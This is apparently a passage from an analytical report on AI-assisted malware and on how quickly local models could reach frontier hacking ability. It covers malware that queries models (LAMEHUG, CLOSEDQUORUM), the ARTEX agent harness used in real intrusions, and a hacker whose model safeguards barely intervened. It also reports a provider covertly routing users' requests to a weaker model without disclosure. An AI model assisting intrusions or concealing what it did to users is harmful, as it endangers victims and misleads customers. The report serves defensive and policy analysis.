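Counting AI malware is also difficult because so much of it never leaves the laboratory. In *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026), Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tried to measure how much reaches real machines. It collected 405 samples with some connection to AI and looked for them in records from computers that run the company's security software. It found 12, or 3%. A separate search of files that customers' systems had sent for analysis found 15 to 20.

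Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, files companies had used to test their own defences, or ordinary malware with an AI product's name attached. Public collections can be misleading in this way. PromptLock, an earlier example, looked like criminals' ransomware but was a university prototype.

Even among the 12 samples, the connection to AI was often slight:

| Malware | Samples | Connection to AI |
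|---|---|---|
| FunkSec ransomware | 8 | Researchers believe a model wrote part of it |
| Fake recipe app with a hidden backdoor | 1 | Unit 42 classes it as a disguised AI application |
| Oyster backdoor, disguised as a Dropbox installer | 1 | Unit 42 says attackers use AI to write such installers quickly |
| Rhadamanthys, which steals information | 1 | Arrived through an attack that used AI |
| File posing as part of a security product | 1 | Arrived alongside AI-themed bait |

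The table follows Unit 42's list of samples, which has eight FunkSec files, although Unit 42 counts seven variants in its text. FunkSec is the only one of the five for which the study gives much reason to think a model wrote the malware itself. Unit 42 doesn't name a model for any of the five, so the study can't show whether attackers used local or hosted models.

The 3% figure counts distinct files, not the share of attacks that involve AI, and one file can reach many victims. The fake recipe app alone turned up at more than 50 organisations and set off over 9,600 alerts. Unit 42 also gives no matching figure for ordinary malware. If only 3% of ordinary samples in public collections reached the same customers, AI malware would be no rarer in practice than any other kind.

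The study came out in August 2026, but its data from customers' computers cover only December 2024 to June 2025, so they cannot include malware created later. The search also covered only Palo Alto Networks' customers, who may be better protected than most people, so malware absent from their machines could still have reached someone else's.

Unit 42 reports that products from its parent company, Palo Alto Networks, detected all 12 samples. It concludes that AI changes how people write malware but not how the malware behaves. This is plausible, but the test was easy. The samples came from collections of files that somebody had already identified, so the study could not count malware that everyone had missed. Palo Alto Networks also has a financial interest in the result because it sells these products.

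The study is more useful as a warning against estimating the number of attacks by counting files, because hundreds of AI-related samples in a public collection may correspond to very few attacks. The samples that had reached customers by mid-2025 were fairly ordinary.

### Malware that a model wrote

FunkSec's developers produced seven versions of their malware in six days in January 2025. Unit 42 takes this pace as a sign of AI assistance, but it is a weak sign because a person without AI can also make small changes to a program and rebuild it several times a week.

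A clearer case is a script that the security company Huntress recovered from a break-in on 3 June 2026. The script mapped a company's user accounts and computers. SC Media's *Threat actor uses AI-generated malware in network intrusion* (2026) lists the signs that a model had written it, including a made-up server name that nobody had replaced, several backup methods for the same job, and far more coloured text than an attacker needs. The script's title was "100% Working AD Information Gathering Script - FULLY FIXED", which suggests that earlier versions had failed.

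The script worked, but it was a small part of the attack. The intruder got in with stolen login details and took the data out with legitimate cloud tools. The script is first-tier malware, and plenty of existing programs collect the same information. The report does not identify the model used. A current local model could probably have written the script, since much smaller models wrote comparable programs in laboratory tests when a person specified the steps.

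The quality of the files in Arctic Wolf's collection varied widely. Some failed at once because they tried to load a Windows program as if it were a Python library. A worm named deepseek_rootkit could spread by itself and mine cryptocurrency, but bugs stopped the rootkit meant to hide it from working. NyxStealer, a password-stealing program, was at the high end. Its developers improved it over six generations and offered it to other criminals. Arctic Wolf thinks experienced groups use AI to speed up their existing work rather than replace it.

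When Arctic Wolf collected the files, 39% of them got past every antivirus product that relies on recognising known code. This is consistent with Unit 42's conclusion, because such products often miss new code at first. Arctic Wolf also tested some of the samples in its laboratory against its own software, which looks at how programs are built and how they behave. The software blocked most of them before they started.

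### Malware that consults a model

Malware that queries a model for instructions while it runs is much rarer. Ryan Fetterman, who led the development of CAIRN, expected a boom after the first case in July 2025. According to TechSpot, a review about a year later found roughly nine named families, some of them research prototypes. CAIRN has since found about 20 more samples. Arctic Wolf's 8% would be nearly 1,800 files, but the company counted individual files that matched a pattern, and one family can include many such files. Most of the uses it saw were primitive, such as generating names or messages.

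The July 2025 case, LAMEHUG, is the most relevant to local models. Ukraine's computer emergency team linked it to a phishing campaign, in which attackers send deceptive messages to get into their victims' systems. Once installed, LAMEHUG obtained commands from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a gaming graphics card. The model was good enough for the attackers, although they used it through Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and didn't need to run it at home.

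Google described another case in November 2025, malware called PROMPTFLUX. It calls Google's closed model Gemini to rewrite the malware's code every hour, in an attempt to avoid detection by antivirus products (SiliconANGLE, 2025).

Malware that includes an AI model doesn't always succeed in using it. SecuriTricks' *Analyzing the Current State of AI Use in Malware* (2026), a summary of an earlier Unit 42 report, describes an information-stealing program that was supposed to use OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo, but the connection was so badly built that it didn't work. The researchers called it "AI theater". A second program used a model to judge whether a computer was safe to infect before installing its malware.

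CLOSEDQUORUM, which Talos announced in September 2026, gives models more control. It has DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini vote on its next action, and it breaks ties by favoring them in that order. If one service is down, it can use the others. The program is built to steal login details and cryptocurrency, and it has no built-in way for a person to send it commands. Talos doesn't know who made it or whether anyone has used it against real victims.

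CLOSEDQUORUM technically belongs in the third tier because it chooses its own actions, but it is far less flexible than the Toronto worm. Its four hosted models choose from a short, fixed list of actions and don't have to devise an attack. A small local model could probably do that too, so the use of hosted models is weak evidence of how much skill the task requires.

Hosted models are practical here because most victims' computers can't run a good model, and defenders could block a model on the attacker's home computer, as they could with the worm. CLOSEDQUORUM avoids both problems by contacting AI services that many companies use every day, but the attacker then depends on those services, which can cancel the access keys.

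| Case | Date | What the model did | Model | Hosted or local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunkSec | January 2025 | Probably wrote part of the code | Unknown | Unknown |
| LAMEHUG | July 2025 | Supplied commands | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Hosted |
| PROMPTFLUX | Reported November 2025 | Rewrote the malware | Gemini | Hosted |
| Information stealer | Reported March 2026 | Nothing, because it didn't work | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Hosted |
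| Huntress script | June 2026 | Wrote the script | Unknown | Unknown |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Reported September 2026 | Voted on the next action | DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemini | Hosted |

In this small group of cases, investigators know which model was used only where the malware itself called one. Hosted models have their clearest advantage in that use, so the four cases involving them don't show that attackers prefer hosted models for writing code.

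### The automated attacks of autumn 2026

The largest wave of AI-assisted attacks in 2026 depended less on malware than on ARTEX, a free harness that appeared in July. Its developer said it was for authorised security testing. ARTEX directs a group of agents through a break-in, from looking for weaknesses to taking the data, and works with whatever model the user connects.

The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) reports that attackers had begun using ARTEX by August. Attacks on South Korean financial institutions exposed personal information on about 67,000 people. Another campaign, against customers of a cloud backup service, made it possible to access more than 2,250 other organisations' accounts. In some intrusions, attackers went from choosing a target to gaining high-level access in under three hours.

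Investigators know more than usual about the models used in these attacks because they could examine the attackers' systems. In *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models*, Vehent (2026) notes that the security company CrowdStrike recovered ARTEX settings and session histories from the group behind the Korean attacks. The FBI reports that Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' systems it covers, and that DeepSeek's Flash models dominated because they were capable, fairly cheap and showed little sign of safeguards.

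ARTEX can also use Claude and GPT models, but the attackers chose models below the frontier. Vehent describes the chosen models as "mid-tier" and says the campaigns applied well-known techniques on a large scale and needed no zero-days.

A mid-tier model may still be too large to run on a home computer. GLM-5.3 Flash, for example, is far too large for a gaming graphics card, even though "Flash" suggests a small model. The FBI describes ARTEX as connecting to outside model providers. Vehent is more concerned about attackers who run open-weight models on their own servers, where no provider can ban them. The same harness supports both arrangements, and neither requires a home computer.

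Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The agency says attackers combine free hacking harnesses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The resellers sell illicit access to hosted models. The NCSC identified ARTEX as the main harness and named five others.

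The NCSC considers the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel. They exploited familiar weaknesses with tools that a typical attacker could already get, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, although the NCSC warns that future harnesses may be quieter. Faisal (2026), in *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*, reports that some attacks still caused downtime and others gave attackers a foothold inside a network.

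The FBI puts more weight on what beginners gain, saying that ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations against many targets. The two agencies' views are compatible, because a tool can offer an experienced attacker nothing new and still let a beginner do things that used to take experience.

Neither agency's account of these attacks describes a surge in AI-built exploits for unknown flaws. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that software companies were finding and fixing far more flaws with AI by November, but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation. AI-built exploits for unknown flaws, the most demanding part of the third tier, were therefore still largely missing from real attacks, even though the largest open-weight models had built them in tests.

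On 5 December the FBI issued a wider warning, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), which treats ARTEX as one example of a shift towards largely automated attacks. It says campaigns since at least October have targeted critical infrastructure around the world, including government and law enforcement. "Super intelligence" here is just the US government's current term for AI, which an executive order requires (Skinner, 2026, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*). Earlier that week, the US cybersecurity agency CISA said it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

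The FBI tells defenders to look for very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found passwords. These signs can reveal that software is directing an attack, but a model on a rented server would produce the same signs as a local one. The FBI also warns that attackers are bypassing traditional malware by taking over the accounts and access keys that programs use to log in to each other. An attacker who can do that may not need to write much malware.

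### Why attackers can manage without local models

Many attackers have little reason to wait for local models to catch up, because they can already use stronger ones cheaply. An RTX 5090 costs as much as about 5,500 of AISI's full cyber-range runs with DeepSeek V4-Pro, and can only hold a much weaker model. Someone who already owns the card has more reason to run a model locally, but that model will still be less capable.

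Hosting also makes it easier to attack many targets at once, because the attacker can send more requests to the service. A fast home machine might need about three hours to write the commands for one long attack. That is close to the pace of the fastest ARTEX intrusions, but attacks on dozens of organisations in one campaign would have to share that machine.

The large open-weight models are good enough for much of this work. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, cites an independent evaluation of Kimi 2.5, a model released in January 2026, one to two months after the closed models it was compared with. Kimi was competitive on structured security tasks but weaker at finding and exploiting flaws. An attacker who relies on known weaknesses can often do without those skills. Deepwatch, a security company, describes a campaign in which the attacker took new flaws from public reports,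 rather than having the model find them, and had DeepSeek's hosted service score how exploitable each one was.

If this argument is right, the lack of confirmed attacks from home computers is poor evidence that local models are incapable, and better local models might change little at first because attackers would be replacing one adequate tool with another.

### What tighter access controls would change

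Hosted access may not stay this easy, because providers can check customers' identities, share information about banned accounts and act against resellers. The more they do this, the more reason attackers have to use a local model, which nobody can switch off. A local model a year behind the frontier is a poor substitute for a hosted one that costs a dollar per attack, but it would be much more useful to an attacker with no hosted access.

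However, an attacker who loses access to closed models has several alternatives to try before a home computer. Hosted open-weight models are the easiest, and the NCSC says attackers already use open models. Controls that only the American frontier companies adopted would hardly affect someone who uses DeepSeek. If the companies hosting open-weight models became stricter too, attackers could rent GPUs and run the same models themselves. Home hardware would matter only if the companies renting out GPUs also checked what their customers were doing, or at least who they were.

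Even then, a well-funded group could run one of the large open-weight models on the most expensive Mac Studio. Smaller models would most help attackers who need secrecy but can't afford such a machine. They would also be useful for malware meant for networks without an internet connection, since such malware can't call a hosted service.

Withdrawing a tool after its release has not worked well so far, and model weights are just as hard to recall. ARTEX's developer took down the original on 8 October, but copies and a paid version remained available. By early November, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet.

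A shift towards local models would be hard to see from victims' networks. It would be easier to see in the settings files that investigators recover from attackers' systems, because a harness has to store the address of the model it uses. If those addresses began to point to the attacker's own machine instead of a hosted service, that would be direct evidence of a shift. Investigators would also need to publish the model's name and size, because the attacker's machine could be a gaming computer or a server with eight data-centre GPUs.

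## The trajectory that would put sophisticated malware within a local model's reach

Local models can probably write most first-tier malware already. Reliable tailored tools and new exploits are harder, and forecasting when local models could produce them requires a standard for comparison. Claude Mythos Preview is the obvious choice because it marked a jump in exploit building and several groups have tested it. A local model could reach Mythos Preview's level within a year or two and still be far behind the frontier models of its day, so matching Mythos Preview and matching the latest frontier models need separate calculations.

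### When a local model could reach Mythos Preview's level

The simplest forecast adds a lag to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview:

| Lag | Date when a local model reaches that level |
|---|---|
| 12 months | April 2027 |
| 18 months | October 2027 |
| 24 months | April 2028 |

Local models probably trail the frontier by 8 to 16 months on hacking tests, and twelve months is the midpoint of that range. This is consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models that run on a gaming graphics card match the frontier within about a year, although that finding is based on general benchmarks.

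The longer lags allow for the size of Mythos Preview's jump. If the model was 3 to 13 months ahead of the trend, as Epoch AI estimated, local models that kept to the old trend would need 15 to 25 months in total to match it.

Large open-weight models didn't need the extra time. GLM-5.3 came close to Mythos Preview on exploits in about four months, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 in under five. Other developers could evidently reproduce whatever caused the jump, so the first two dates in the table are more likely than the last.

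All three dates depend on the lag staying roughly constant, on companies continuing to publish small models, and on a model compressed for home use keeping most of its ability. The dates are for matching Mythos Preview's results in tests, most of which had no active defenders. A local model that reached this level in 2027 might still write tools that fail on a monitored network.

### How quickly the same ability fits into a smaller model

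The rate at which small models improve gives another estimate. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's capability density as its effective size divided by its actual size. The effective size is the number of parameters a standard reference model would need to get the same score. A 10-billion-parameter model that performs as well as a 30-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

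Xiao and colleagues calculated the density of 29 open-weight base models, which are models that haven't yet had the later training that turns them into assistants. They used five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and short programming tasks. The highest density available at any time, ρ, fitted this formula:

ln(ρ) = A × t + B

Here t is the time in days, B is a constant and A is about 0.007. Dividing ln 2 by 0.007 gives 99 days, so the highest density doubled every 3.3 months. For example, a model with 2.4 billion parameters from February 2024 did about as well as one with 7 billion from September 2023. A later version of the analysis, with data up to April 2025, gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*.

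At 3.3 months per halving, the number of parameters needed to match GLM-5.3 would fall from 700 billion to 100 billion in about nine months and to 30 billion in 15. GLM-5.3 was announced in August 2026, so the largest local models would match it in May 2027, and models that fit on a gaming card would match it in November 2027. GLM-5.3 is a little weaker than Mythos Preview on the Cyber ECI, so matching Mythos Preview would take slightly longer. These dates are close to the ones in the table, although the two methods use mostly different data.

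Alibaba's pace on the ECI was even faster. Two of its models with similar scores, released seven months apart, imply a halving time of two and a half months.

However, the densing law is based on short questions, and hacking often requires long sequences of dependent steps. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the growth rate also changes with the benchmarks and reference models used. Developers also can't simply shrink a good large model, because pruning (cutting parts out of a trained model) and distillation usually produced a model with a lower density than the original in the researchers' comparisons.

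*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* gives a stronger reason for doubt. It tests models on facts they can't work out by reasoning, such as the year an obscure museum opened or the field of a little-known computer scientist. Across 100 open-weight models, newer ones scored hardly any better than older ones of the same size. The gain was 0.13 percentage points a month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law would predict 1.29. Newer small models reason better than older ones, but they don't seem to recall obscure facts any better.

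A small model might therefore match Mythos Preview on a benchmark that supplies the source code and still do badly against an unusual industrial controller, unless its harness could look up the documentation.

Progress has also been uneven. AIMultiple, an industry research site, divided the benchmark scores of 99 models by the resources they used. The resulting index rose 55% in 2024, 362% in 2025 and 105% in 2026. The index mixes active parameters with training computation and price, so it doesn't measure how fast models shrink, but the uneven growth is still a reason not to assume that every year will be like 2025.

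### Why cheaper models are not always smaller

The cost of using AI has fallen at a similar rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest cost of reaching given scores on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, which cost about 30 cents a question with OpenAI's o3 in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

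*The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of the yearly fall, which range from about threefold on one mathematics benchmark to 1,000-fold at some levels of performance.

The cost of an answer can fall 13-fold in a year without models of a given ability becoming 13 times smaller, even though a density that doubles every 3.3 months grows at a similar rate, about 12-fold a year. That cost is the price per token times the number of tokens, and a company can reduce either without making the model smaller. It can buy more efficient chips, accept a lower profit or train the model to reason more briefly. Using fewer active parameters in a mixture of experts makes it cheaper to run but doesn't reduce the memory it needs. A data centre can also lower its cost per answer by serving many users each time it reads the parameters, which a home user with one task can't do.

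A model can be cheaper to run without being smaller. In AISI's tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost about a fortieth as much per cyber-range run as GLM-5.2, even though it has more than twice as many parameters. Companies with closed models like GPT-5.6 Luna don't publish their models' sizes, so outsiders can't tell how much of the saving came from a smaller model.

The economist Alex Tabarrok uses the same figures in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (2026) to argue that the threat from open-weight models is smaller than it appears, because frontier models are getting cheaper as well as better. This is a good argument about commercial competition, but it applies only partly to attackers. Cheap hosted models give them less reason to buy a powerful computer, but an attacker who uses a local model to avoid being monitored won't switch to a closed one just because it gets cheaper.

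### How long a same-date match would take

To match the frontier models of the same date, local models would have to improve faster than frontier models for long enough to close the gap. If the frontier's time horizon, the length of task its models can manage, doubles every 5.7 months, the recent rate reported by The Decoder, a model that is 12 months behind is 12 ÷ 5.7 = 2.1 doublings behind, or a factor of 4.3. When frontier models can manage three-hour tasks, the local model can manage tasks of about 42 minutes.

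Each month the frontier gains 1/5.7 of a doubling, and local models gain one divided by their own doubling time. The gap closes by the difference between the two:

months to parity = log₂(gap) ÷ (1/local doubling time − 1/frontier doubling time)

If local models doubled every 4.7 months, they would gain on the frontier by 0.037 doublings a month. Closing a gap of 2.1 doublings would take 56 months, or until August 2031. The result is extremely sensitive to the local doubling time:

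| Local doubling time | Months until parity |
|---|---|
| 3.5 months | 19 |
| 4.1 months | 31 |
| 4.7 months | 56 |
| 5.0 months | 86 |
| 5.7 months | Never |
| More than 5.7 months | Never, and the gap widens |

Nobody has published a doubling time for local models, so none of these rows is a forecast. The 4.7-month figure is for frontier models and comes from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it completes 80% of the time, instead of 50%. If frontier time horizons do double every 4.7 months, a 12-month lag is a 5.9-fold gap, and local models doubling at the same rate would never close it.

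AISI's estimate is uncertain. The institute estimated a doubling time of eight months in November 2025, then revised it to 4.7 months in February 2026. Leaving out any one model changes the February estimate to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In the table, that much uncertainty about the local rate can change the result from two and a half years to seven.

The test also has few tasks left that are difficult for the best models. Its longest task takes an expert about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview completed all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well above the earlier trend, but AISI couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. Researchers will need longer tasks to find out how far ahead the frontier is now.

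AISI's measured lags allow a rough estimate for the large open-weight models. The midpoint of those lags fell from 8 months in 2025 to 5.5 months about a year later, so in 12 months the open-weight models made progress that had taken the frontier 14.5 months. If the frontier's horizon doubled every 5.7 months, theirs doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, they would catch up in a little over two years.

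But when AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, it found the gap had stayed about the same. Local models show no sign of catching up either. On general benchmarks, they lagged by about seven months in mid-2025 and at least ten in early 2026, though the two figures come from different measures.

### Whether the gap will close or widen

A formula with constant growth rates may be wrong. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the gap between open and closed models moves in cycles. A closed laboratory finds a new way to make models more useful and jumps ahead, then the others work out what it did and copy it. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasoned at length before it answered, started one cycle in September 2024, and open-weight models took 8.5 months to match it. The current cycle, of models that work as agents, began with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2,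 which open-weight models matched in 4.8 and 6 months respectively.

Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era, but they base this on only three eras. They measure the time taken to match the first model of each era, and the frontier has usually moved past that model by the time it is matched. Even if the pattern continues, every new era starts with a new gap. Dborin's forecast of parity on 3 December 2026, which extended a shrinking lag to zero, has already failed. The composite score used by Cloutier and colleagues is also a limited measure of usefulness. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on it, but the team still prefers Fable for its daily work.

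In the Interconnects newsletter post *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), researcher Nathan Lambert expects the gap between open and closed models to widen. Lambert is surprised that it hasn't already, given how much more computing power the closed laboratories have. Developers increasingly train models on tasks that resemble real work, and closed laboratories can learn from the many people who use their products for such work every day. Lambert also thinks closed models are more robust in ways that benchmarks don't measure. *How far behind are open models?* found that open-weight models' lag has grown since January 2025, which fits Lambert's expectation.

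Lambert thinks the long-term outcome depends more on economics than on technical ability, because a company can keep releasing expensive models only if somebody pays for them. Lambert expected Chinese open-weight laboratories to have trouble raising money as soon as late 2026, with the effect on their models appearing three to nine months later. American support may be weakening too. In November Lambert called the resignation of NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, a major setback for open models in the United States. NVIDIA has a financial interest in supporting these models because it wants to avoid depending on a few large customers that could design their own chips.

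So far, companies have kept publishing the weights of important models, as Moonshot, Amazon and Alibaba all did in November and December 2026. By Lambert's timing, though, a funding shortage might not have visible effects until well into 2027.

A funding shortage would probably affect the largest models before home-sized ones, which are much cheaper to train. Lambert also expects companies to want efficient, specialised open models for automating repetitive work, and some of those would fit on a home computer. Small models could therefore keep improving while the frontier pulled further ahead. In that case they would not match the frontier models of the same date, but they would reach any fixed level of ability just as soon.

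### Restrictions on distillation

Frontier companies can try to slow their followers by blocking distillation, which means training a model on a frontier model's answers. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent requests that looked like distillation to the weaker Opus 4.8 without telling the user. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, researchers accused the company of hampering open-source research and misleading its customers. Anthropic apologised and made the safeguard visible on 11 June. The next day Amazon told the White House about a way around Fable's safeguards, and the White House responded with export controls covering all foreign nationals. Anthropic found the rule too complex to comply with and temporarily withdrew both Fable and Mythos.

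Lambert thinks changes in access to distillation won't decide the balance between open and closed models, because Chinese laboratories have enough talent and computing power of their own. GLM-5.3's training is consistent with this, since Z.ai improved the model's hacking through practice, which doesn't require a stronger model to learn from. Restrictions on distillation could matter more for general skills, where a stronger model's worked answers are an efficient source of training data.

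The restrictions have a bigger gap for local models, because a developer who wants to train a model with 30 billion parameters doesn't need a closed teacher. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro can serve as teachers instead, and no company can cut off access to them because their weights are public. Limits on distillation can therefore delay large open-weight models from reaching a given level, but once they reach it, the limits do little to delay small models from following.

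### Memory prices, release decisions and filtered training data

Xiao and colleagues expected cheaper chips and denser models together to raise the ability available at a given hardware price faster than either trend would alone. But in 2026 memory prices rose. The 128 GB DGX Spark became 75% more expensive, so a given sum bought 43% less memory. At the densing law's rate, models shrink enough to make up for that in 2.7 months. The price of an RTX 5090 more than tripled, which would take nearly six months to offset. If models shrink only half as fast, these delays double. Expensive memory can therefore delay when a typical household could run such a model, but it matters much less to a criminal group that can pay for a better machine.

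Release decisions could have a larger effect, because a local model exists only if somebody publishes its weights. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require users to register for access to their most capable hacking models. A two-week delay hardly changes a forecast measured in years, but the forecast would change a lot if Alibaba and Google stopped publishing small models, at least until another developer took their place.

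Lambert thinks a ban on open models would be impossible to enforce, because training a model near the frontier is fairly cheap compared with running one for millions of customers, and some other country would eventually publish one. The argument is stronger for small models, which cost less to train. Training 30 billion parameters on 12 trillion tokens takes about 2 × 10²⁴ operations. An A100 that completes 125 trillion useful operations a second would need 4.8 million hours, which costs $5 million to $10 million at $1 to $2 an hour. The estimate excludes staff, data, failed experiments and the later training that made GLM-5.3 good at hacking, but many governments and companies could afford several times as much.

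Publishing the weights of a powerful model doesn't let everyone use it, either. Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* points out that using a model on the scale of Mythos also takes a good harness and a lot of computing power. A model that ran on a home computer would need much less computing power, but an attacker would still need a good harness.

Developers can also publish a model but leave attack material out of its training data. Moonshot did this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81% as a result. Its predecessor had scored 33%. The new generation had raised the odds of success about 19-fold, and removing the material cut those odds by a little more than half. The remaining improvement probably came largely from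 general skill at programming and long tasks, which Moonshot would not want to remove because its customers pay for it.

Filtering might work better on a small model, which has less room for knowledge and less general skill to fall back on. Moonshot's figures don't show whether this is true, because they come from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far too large to run on a gaming graphics card. Filtering is also voluntary, so if one company published an unfiltered small model, attackers could use that one.

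### What a year-old ability is still worth

An ability that was dangerous in April 2026 may be less dangerous in 2027, because defenders had it first. AISI calls this lag preparation time, and how much it helps defenders depends on how they use it.

Suppose that a model at Mythos Preview's level can find a certain set of flaws in a product. Before attackers have such a model at home, defenders use theirs to find and fix some of these flaws, and some of the product's users install the fixes. The share of the attackers' original opportunities that remains is one minus the product of those two fractions:

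| Flaws fixed | Machines updated | Opportunities left |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 19% |
| 90% | 50% | 55% |
| 30% | 90% | 73% |

A browser that updates itself could come close to the first row. Hospital equipment and old routers are more like the second row, since their owners often install fixes late or never. The third row might describe software whose maintainers have no access to a frontier model or no time to deal with what it finds.

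Firefox is the best-documented case of defenders using their head start. With help from Claude Opus 4.6, its developers fixed 22 security bugs in version 148. Version 150, released in April 2026, fixed 271 that an early version of Mythos Preview had found, according to Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered*. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in total that month, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months combined, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase to stronger models and much better ways of directing them and filtering out false findings.

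A local model that reached Mythos Preview's level in 2027 would have to look for flaws that Mythos Preview had missed or that programmers had introduced since. By then, defenders would have checked the new code with a stronger model. A model a year behind the frontier might therefore be of very little use for finding unknown flaws in well-maintained software.

A local model could be much more useful against flaws that are already public. Attackers have historically exploited only 5 to 6% of discovered vulnerabilities, according to the law and policy journal Just Security, because exploitation has been slow, expensive work for experts. Many of the other flaws didn't seem worth the effort. If a model on a home computer could write the exploits for little more than the price of electricity, attackers could go back to these old flaws on any system where the fix hadn't been installed.

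A head start doesn't help much against attacks on the patch gap, either, because a year of preparation adds nothing against a flaw discovered only last week. The Firefox exploits that Epoch AI obtained from GLM-5.3 relied on newly published fixes. If a local model could do the same in 2027, the outcome would depend on whether users received the update before the exploit was ready. Slower home hardware would give defenders extra hours or days.

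### Whether restricting frontier models still makes sense

Some commentators conclude from the progress of open-weight models that restricting frontier models is pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, a newsletter published by Lawfare, calls keeping dangerous models from criminals "an unwinnable battle". Uren wants governments to prepare for a world where everyone has a model as good as Mythos 5 on their desktop computer, mainly by improving the security of public and private systems. If the same lags of 12 to 24 months hold, that would happen between June 2027 and June 2028.

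Uren's main example is a hacker in Ethiopia who broke into at least 14 companies with help from Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The security firm OALABS studied the hacker's files and found that the hacker was careless, not very skilled, and often gave the models only vague instructions. The two closed models' safeguards hardly interfered. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one violation of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine.

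The available evidence suggests that Uren goes too far in saying the same hacker could now "easily" do this with a local model such as Qwen 3.6. In Palisade's self-replication test, Opus 4.5 took full control of the server in every run, and Qwen3.6-27B did so in 58% of runs. An attacker with many possible victims could accept that failure rate. But this hacker relied on the model to fill in missing knowledge, which is where small models are weakest.

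The example supports Uren's point that a model often can't distinguish an authorised security test from a crime. Stricter refusals would therefore also hinder defenders.

Restricting access to a frontier model "only buys time", as Just Security says, but that time can be useful. Mozilla used the first weeks of it to fix hundreds of flaws. The case for restriction is strongest for software that updates quickly and whose developers get early access. It is much weaker for organisations that take more than a year to replace vulnerable equipment, because a local model with the same abilities could arrive before they finish.
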